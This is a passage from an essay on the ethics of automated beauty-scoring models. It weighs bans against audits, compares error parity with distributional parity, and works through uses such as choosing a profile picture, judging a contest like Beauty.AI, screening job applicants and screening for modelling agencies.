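Defenders of scoring can rightly point out that people will judge each other's looks anyway and that human juries have a poor record. But a human judge's verdict is plainly somebody's opinion, while automated scores have what Benjamin calls an "allure of objectivity", which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. Automated scores are also easy to apply to everybody.

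A ban is harder to justify for audits. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* compared 27 image generators, and without scoring models it would have needed human ratings of more than 50,000 faces. Benjamin accepts that biased programs can be useful in this way, as a "black mirror" that exposes inequality. But an audit reports averages for groups and doesn't have to tell anyone their score, so a rule against scoring identifiable people would let most audits continue. The rule would mainly hurt people who want a score for a sensible purpose, such as choosing a profile picture.

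### A recommendation, a contest and a hiring screen

Whether a beauty score is defensible depends heavily on how people use it, even if the model accurately predicts how 60 volunteers in one city would rate a photograph.

A woman who lives there uses the model to choose between two pictures of herself. She wants to know what local people would think, so the model should be as accurate for faces like hers as for anyone else's. Distributional parity hardly matters, because adding half a point to both pictures doesn't change which one scores higher. The model may still give her bad advice, such as repeatedly recommending an overexposed picture because the volunteers prefer lighter skin. But she can see that and ignore the advice, and nobody else is worse off.

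In a contest, the same half point can decide who wins, and the losers include people who did not choose the standard. The organisers could still defend the result if they announced the winners as the favourites of those 60 volunteers and checked that the software accepted and measured everyone's photographs equally well. Anyone who disliked the jury could then stay away. Beauty.AI could have met these modest conditions, but it promised an impartial opinion about beauty, which no program could have supplied.

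An employer might use the score to shorten a list of applicants for an accounting job. Neither kind of parity would make this fair. Under error parity, the score would apply the volunteers' prejudices to the applicants. Under distributional parity, each race could get its share of the interviews, but the interviews would go to the best-looking people of each race. The employer should leave the score out, because looks have nothing to do with accounting and people who need work can't avoid being scored as easily as people who enter contests can.

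Hamel and Busch mention a less clear case, automated screening by modelling and acting agencies, where looks are arguably part of the job. An agency could more easily defend a program that predicts what a particular client wants than one presented as a measure of beauty in general. But a program trained on past bookings would learn the industry's old, narrow ideal and give the agency a seemingly objective reason to keep booking the same kind of people.
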